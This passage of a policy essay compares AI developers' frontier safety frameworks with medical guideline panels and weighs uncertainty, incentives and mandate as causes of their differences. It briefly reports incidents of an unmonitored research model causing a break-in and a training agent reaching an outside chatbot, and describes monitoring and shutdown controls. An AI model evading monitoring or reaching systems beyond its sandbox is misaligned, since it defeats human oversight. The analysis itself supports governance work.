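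*Do peers already use practices that could close the gap?* The USPSTF publishes estimates of deaths prevented, false alarms and overdiagnosed cancers for the same 1,000 women. A medical society that published only the deaths prevented could not blame a lack of data for leaving out the false alarms and overdiagnosed cancers. Similarly, if one AI developer already follows a practice without too much burden, a competitor that doesn't can't blame immature science. The competitor may still have a good reason, such as a different product or far fewer staff, but it should be able to name one.

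An old dispute about stenting, which opens a narrowed artery with a small tube, shows how comparing guideline panels can separate specialists' attachment to their own technique from their financial interest in it. American heart associations recommended considering stenting for some patients with narrowed neck arteries but no symptoms. Britain's guideline body reviewed the same evidence and found it inadequate. Specialists trained in this kind of stenting dominated both panels, so attachment to the technique can't easily explain the difference. The Americans mostly worked in a system that pays doctors for each procedure, while the British worked in the National Health Service. Payment is therefore a plausible explanation, although one pair of panels can't rule out others.

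### Where the comparison breaks down

Medical researchers can eventually count deaths. Even the weak trial evidence on screening women in their forties gives a range for the benefit, so a panel that claimed screening halved deaths in that group would contradict the trials. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused by AI or could ethically run a trial to get them.

A record without catastrophes is limited evidence of safety. If developers released 50 highly dangerous models and no catastrophe followed, the true risk could still be as high as about 6% per release, because at that level of risk, 50 releases would pass without a catastrophe about one time in 20. This calculation assumes that the 50 models are alike, but newer models are usually more capable.

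AI guidance depends on *surrogate outcomes*, measurements that stand in for the result people care about. A heart drug may increase the amount of blood the heart pumps without helping patients live longer. Similarly, a model's score on a virology test may be a poor guide to whether the model would help someone cause a pandemic. GRADE marks down this kind of evidence, so most evidence about catastrophic AI risk would probably rate as low or very low. With evidence this weak, honest developers could set very different thresholds, which makes it harder to detect a developer whose interest influenced its threshold.

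AI safety guidance also has too few issuers for statistical analysis. Twelve guidelines were too few to establish whether radiologists affect advice on mammograms, and METR found only twelve published company safety policies. Medical researchers could also read most of what the panels had read, whereas AI companies keep some of their most important evidence private. An outsider who applies the four tests to an AI company may find a suspicious pattern but be unable to see the evidence that would explain it.

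## Uncertainty, incentives or mandate as the source of each difference

The four tests from medicine can show which explanations for conflicting AI guidance are more likely, even without the companies' private evidence. The documents may differ because the science is immature, because issuers protect their interests, or because the documents serve different purposes. Each explanation fits at least one case very well.

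The best evidence for scientific uncertainty as a source of difference is a mistake that hurt OpenAI itself. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to a briefing by Pachocki reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI made this mistake even though nobody outside the company could have known the model better. Two developers could honestly disagree about a threshold for the same reason. But monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, so underestimating the danger had saved OpenAI money.

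xAI gives the best case for interest. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI may have decided that the tests were poor measures of danger. However, a company that reaches this conclusion just after its model has failed them needs a good explanation.

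The best example of a difference that comes from mandate is METR's example framework, since METR has no model to sell. METR wrote it to help companies comply with the EU Code and SB 53. It warns that it doesn't consider the document state-of-the-art, doesn't believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels, and would not necessarily recommend its contents if the law didn't require them. Critics might have accused a developer of doing the minimum if it had published the same text, but METR was only writing a compliance document.

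### Companies with the same interests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to frontier models and would benefit from thresholds that let them keep releasing them. Yet OpenAI has detailed thresholds for hacking while Anthropic's policy has none, and only Google has one for manipulation. If a shared commercial interest determined these choices, the three companies would probably have left out the same dangers.

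One of the three companies may have left out the threshold that would hurt its business most, but this explanation doesn't fit all of them. OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation, and setting one could hurt its business because its chatbot has an enormous audience. But Google has an enormous audience too, and it set a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, and it might not want one because it sells models with strong hacking abilities to security professionals. But OpenAI has thresholds for hacking, even though it offers its own hacking tools to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

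Agreement between companies can suggest self-interest more strongly than disagreement does. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The lack of a clear limit suits every developer, because nobody can accuse a company of exceeding a limit it never stated. Uncertainty explains why companies avoid probabilities, but it does little to justify giving no clear limit, since one of the criteria accepts a tolerance described in words, such as a scenario.

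### The record of revisions

Companies have both loosened and tightened their frameworks since April 2025. The table gives the main changes and the companies' reasons.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion | Looser | Tracked risks must meet five criteria; other policies deal with persuasion |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced Safeguards Reports | Tighter | To explain the design of safeguards and verify that they work |
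| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Looser | A jailbreak is likelier than a theft to give many people an unguarded model |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for manipulation and required safety cases for some internal uses | Tighter | Its research had identified ways that models manipulate people; large internal deployments can also be risky |
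| February 2026 | Anthropic | Ended its unconditional commitments to keep risk acceptable | Looser | One company can't control the total risk, and costly triggers discourage honest assessments |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Introduced Risk Reports and gave its Trust a power of approval over some of them | Tighter | To improve public awareness of the risks and explain its decisions |
| April 2026 | Google | Added tracked levels below some critical levels | Tighter | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
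| April 2026 | Google | Raised security for three kinds of danger to Level 2+ | Tighter | None in its short announcement |

Five of the eight changes are tighter, so companies don't revise only in their own favour. But the count is misleading because some changes burden a company much more than others. Anthropic's two looser changes removed a promise that could have stopped a product and a duty to defend against people inside the company. Most of the tighter changes added reports or earlier warnings, the main exception being Google's higher security level. Reports and warnings are useful, but a company can usually adopt them without delaying a release.

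A better test of the looser revisions is whether new evidence came first and would have convinced someone with nothing to gain. OpenAI's case for excluding persuasion from its tracked risks is mixed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. But Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI never explains why the risks it excludes fail the five criteria. Three months after OpenAI's update, the independent experts who drafted the EU Code made it compulsory to address manipulation, and Google added a manipulation threshold two months after that. People outside OpenAI evidently weren't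 convinced, although this may be because they cared more about manipulation, not because they judged the evidence differently.

The same OpenAI revision shows why outsiders should check what a threshold triggers as well as how it is worded. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High rating for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls, whereas a High rating in biology also triggers safeguards against misuse. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it tracked three dangers while promising much less for self-improvement than for the other two. The post also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

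Anthropic's change on insiders looks worse because the company narrowed the security standard in the same month that it had to meet it. Its argument about jailbreaks supports spending more on filters, but it is a weak reason to stop requiring protection against insiders, who could steal a model no matter how good its filters were. Anthropic may have been right that nobody could yet meet the original standard, but in that case the main reason for the change was feasibility, not lower risk.

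Anthropic ended its unconditional commitments in steps, each of which gave it more freedom. In 2023, according to GovAI, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy broadened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, weaker safeguards have been the default, and Anthropic promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead.

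The February rewrite also removed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated research, at a time when the company's automated tests could no longer show that its models were below it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The company also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the new version.

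The best evidence against a purely selfish explanation is that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the remaining threshold, and that it delayed its next model. A company trying only to avoid obligations would be unlikely to do either. But by then crossing the threshold had much lighter consequences than under the old policy, so Anthropic had less to lose by announcing it. This is roughly what Karnofsky predicted when he argued that drastic triggers discourage honest assessments. His argument and the selfish explanation both imply weaker promises, but only his implies that the company will then be more candid.

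Google's revisions are mostly easier to defend. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that Google DeepMind extended safety cases to large internal deployments of advanced research models because these could be dangerous before release. But they also say the company "sharpened" its critical levels to focus on the threats that need the strictest treatment. This may have left some lesser dangers without a threshold, though the tracked levels of April 2026 appear to restore part of that coverage.

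### Has OpenAI published its new framework?

OpenAI had not published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* by early December 2026, more than three months after announcing the rewrite. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI says it is replacing the document because progress on its upcoming models requires a broader approach. In August, it said the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices.

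OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview published on 18 November, is the nearest thing to a replacement. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, so isolation protects much less.

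日本時事新聞 describes a September incident in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI now has a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system would have helped little in September if most of the delay came from deciding whether to give the order.

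OpenAI has therefore tightened its practice before its written policy. This is evidence against explaining its choices by self-interest alone, since the changes delayed research and used computing power that the company could have sold. The newest safeguards appear in blog posts, so OpenAI can contradict them in a later post without publishing a new version of the framework.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI broke up the group most closely associated with the framework shortly before announcing that the framework needed rewriting. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is correct, so the reported breakup should carry little weight.

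### One company, two documents

OpenAI's two current frameworks offer a natural comparison, because the same company wrote both with the same knowledge of its models.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Explaining compliance with the law |
| Harm that counts | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
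| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, with an exploratory approach |

The financial threshold in OpenAI's voluntary document is at least 200 times as high as the one in its legal document. OpenAI can't have learned enough about economic damage between the two to explain that gap. It took the lower figures from California's law and the category of manipulation from the EU Code, so the different mandates explain these differences almost completely. METR has nothing to sell, and its compliance template confirms that a change of mandate is enough to change what an honest author writes.

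The comparison is less conclusive about OpenAI's original decision on persuasion. OpenAI wrote about manipulation when the law required it to, so the subject wasn't impossible to address, but its public framework still has no tiers for manipulation. The science may be too immature, or OpenAI may have done only as much as it had to. Google's threshold suggests that a company can write a rough one now.

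Anthropic also keeps two documents, the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the legal Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary one because they found it more comprehensive. OpenAI does much the same, so two competitors have put their more ambitious material where a regulator is less likely to enforce it. The law didn't require this, so mandate explains why each company has two documents better than it explains which promises went into each.

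Amodei's November essay gives an unusually direct measure of how much an incentive changes a safeguard. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones "much shorter" than the delay of at least 60 days he wants from everyone. He argues that even 14 days prevents a new model from immediately improving the next and gives researchers some time to study it. He proposed both numbers on the same day with the same evidence, and the main difference is whether competitors must wait too, so competition accounts for most of the gap of at least 46 days.

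Anthropic's proposals for the whole industry are also open to suspicion, because a company can sincerely want a law that binds its rivals and still prefer one that it would find easy to follow. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) sets itself the goal of making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a bill already before Congress, and doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

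### Which gaps could companies close now?

If one company already follows a practice, its competitors can't easily blame immature science for not adopting it. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, provide the most detailed evidence on this. They scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored less than firm ones. One researcher assessed each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

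Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between this combined score and the median varies with the kind of practice.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined | Median as a share of the combined score |
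|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as risk officers and audits | 20% | 75% | 27% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 39% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 33% |

Companies are furthest behind best practice in governance, where other industries solved many of the problems long ago, rather than in risk analysis, where methods are newest. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving an internal audit team. Immature science therefore cannot be the only obstacle, since a company can appoint an auditor without a better test for biological weapons.

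Scientific uncertainty fits the low scores for analysis much better. Even the best practices combined score only 39% on analysis, so a company can't close most of the gap by copying its competitors. Safeguards against loss of control are also underdeveloped everywhere, and companies mostly describe research they hope to do. Almost no company scored above zero for looking for unknown kinds of risk. This is harder to excuse, because the EU Code already requires signatories to look beyond the four dangers it lists.

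Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves, saying that studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". OpenAI faced the same weak evidence but put most of these subjects in a research category, so the state of the science can't explain why the two companies differ. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and may reasonably have different priorities, but it should then defend its choice on those grounds.

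The scores have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge:

- They measure published promises, not conduct. xAI released Grok 4 without the results it had promised to share, while another company may do more privately than it writes down.
- They reward a process even if it is badly designed. A company can score well for having a threshold that is far too high.
- Scoring depends on judgement, although the authors publish their reasons for all 780 scores.
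- The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is unusually careless.

The combined score of 54% probably also overstates what is achievable. It takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it includes scoring errors that happen to be generous. If every company deserved 25% on a criterion and the scorers mistakenly gave one of them 50%, the imaginary company would get 50%. No real company has shown that it can follow all the best practices together, either.

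Rankings also change with the method. The study gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it covered more than written commitments. The study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The study is therefore better evidence of which practices companies neglect than of which company is safest today.

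Size can't explain all the neglect. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, while the much smaller G42 scored 38%, even though DeepMind's parent company has plenty of auditors. Google may have proper oversight that its framework doesn't describe, in which case it could close part of the gap by adding a few pages about that oversight.

### Issuers with no model to sell

Regulators, standards bodies, institutes and outside evaluators have interests of their own, including budgets, access and political approval. These interests are sometimes better documented than those of companies, because governments debate more of their business in public. California legislators dropped SB 53's audit requirement to reduce opposition, and New York cut the penalties in its bill after the governor objected to the bill. No new finding about AI risk prompted either change. But Illinois legislators faced many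 of the same companies and still required an audit, so lobbying doesn't fully determine the result.

The European Commission needed developers to sign its Code for it to have much effect, which may help explain why the final text dropped the third draft's minimum security level. The experts who wrote it may also have decided that any fixed level would soon be out of date. The AI Office also has an interest in rules that a staff of 36 can enforce. Requiring developers to submit reports suits a staff that size much better than requiring the Office to repeat every test.

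Politics explains the deletions that the White House ordered from NIST's framework after a change of administration. It doesn't explain why the framework has no capability thresholds, because NIST had already left them out in 2023, under a different president. ISO sets no strict limit either, and the likely reason is the two bodies' shared mandate to write for every kind of organisation. A strict limit would also put off many buyers of ISO's standards, but commercial interest can't explain NIST's choice, because NIST gives its framework away.

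Safety institutes depend on ministers for money and on developers for access, so an institute might soften a report about a company that could withhold its next model. UK AISI's findings on Mythos 5 count against this, since they embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. A fuller test would compare an institute's reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models. If it were consistently harsher about open-weight models, even after allowing for their real weaknesses, its need for access would be a likely reason.

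The politicians who oversee safety institutes probably influence what the institutes study more than what they find. The American institute shifted towards comparisons with foreign models after the Commerce Secretary changed its mandate. Readers should therefore expect more published weaknesses in Chinese models than in American ones, even if both are equally weak, though the change in mandate doesn't make the institute's results on DeepSeek wrong.

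METR also needs access, and it has several times criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the risk was low. An evaluator might write that to keep a good relationship with the company, or because its own evidence was reassuring. METR's finding in November that AI progress had sped up considerably is harder to explain as a favour to Anthropic.

Evaluators can also have an interest in alarming results. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI may attract more money and attention when it finds a danger. SaferAI has more specific interests, since it helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third, and its criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. Stelling and colleagues disclose the work for G42 and publish their reasoning, so readers can check the score more easily than they can check most companies' own judgements.

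### When disagreement is useful

Some differences may be worth keeping whatever their cause. GovAI argues that the industry shouldn't settle too early on one approach, because current frameworks won't remain adequate as models improve. If every developer had copied Anthropic's first policy in 2023, all would have inherited its fixed testing schedule and its poorly chosen threshold for self-copying. Stelling's combined score offers some support for this argument, since the best of the companies' different practices together score much higher than any single framework.

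OpenAI and Anthropic are now proposing different kinds of limit for the whole industry. Reece reads Amodei as mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman as more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Nobody knows which limit would work better. If lawmakers chose one now, they might discover too late that developers could easily get round it.

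But letting methods compete also makes it more likely that at least one company misses a danger. Suppose three companies each have a similar model with the same dangerous ability, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If all three use the same test, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the ability and an 80% chance that they all find it. If they use three independent tests, the chance that they all miss it falls below 1%. However, the chance that at least one misses it rises from 20% to 49%, and that company may release its model without safeguards.

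The first effect outweighs the second only if companies tell each other what they find and act on it. This is a good argument for different tests and different kinds of safeguard if everyone publishes comparable results. It is a much weaker argument for different limits on acceptable harm, because the public bears the risk whichever company has the loosest limit. It does not support differences in disclosure, because secrecy prevents the comparison that would make the other differences useful.

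### A verdict on each difference

In the table below, high confidence means one of the tests nearly rules out the main alternatives. Low confidence means the evidence fits several explanations about equally well. The verdicts are only about why documents differ, so a policy with an innocent explanation may still be inadequate.

| Difference | Evidence for uncertainty | Evidence for incentives | Evidence for mandate | Verdict and confidence |
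|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines for uplift | No published trial compares them all | Weak; OpenAI and Google chose demanding baselines | Weak; the policies have the same job | Mainly uncertainty; low |
| OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm | None; the same company wrote both | The higher figure leaves OpenAI more freedom | The lower figure follows California's law | Mandate; high |
| Whether to set a threshold for manipulation | Campaigns are hard to test for, and Google calls its threshold exploratory | OpenAI dropped persuasion without showing which criterion it failed | The EU Code makes the subject compulsory | Mandate within OpenAI, high; mixed between companies, low |
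| Anthropic's lack of a hacking threshold | Weak; OpenAI has detailed ones | Anthropic sells this ability, but so does OpenAI | Weak; the policies have the same job | Unexplained; low |
| Whether doubt counts as crossing a threshold | Test results are often ambiguous | Requiring proof of danger allows earlier releases | Weak; the policies have the same job | Uncertainty, plus a choice about caution; moderate |
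| Thresholds for the speed of AI research | Nobody has an agreed measure of progress | A higher threshold postpones duties, but Anthropic declared its own met | Weak; the policies have the same job | Mainly uncertainty; low |
| Security for model weights | The skill of future thieves is hard to predict | Anthropic excluded insiders in the month its standard took effect | The EU Code leaves the level to each company | Incentives played some part; moderate |
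| Weaker promises when competitors are careless | Nobody knows how much a lone pause would help | Anthropic waits 14 days alone but wants at least 60 for everyone | Only a law can bind competitors | Incentives, from competition; high |
| Missing risk officers and audits | Very little; other industries have them | Weak oversight leaves executives freer | Companies may describe governance elsewhere | Incentives or neglect; moderate |
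| Whether outside testing is compulsory | Qualified testers are scarce | Outsiders may find problems or leak secrets | Regulators can demand what companies would only offer | Mandate and incentives; moderate |
| NIST and ISO setting no thresholds | No single limit suits every use | ISO sells its standards, but NIST gives its framework away | Both write for every kind of organisation | Mandate; high |
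| Institutes rarely prescribing limits | Many tests are immature | Institutes need access and political support | They have no power to license models | Mandate and uncertainty; moderate |
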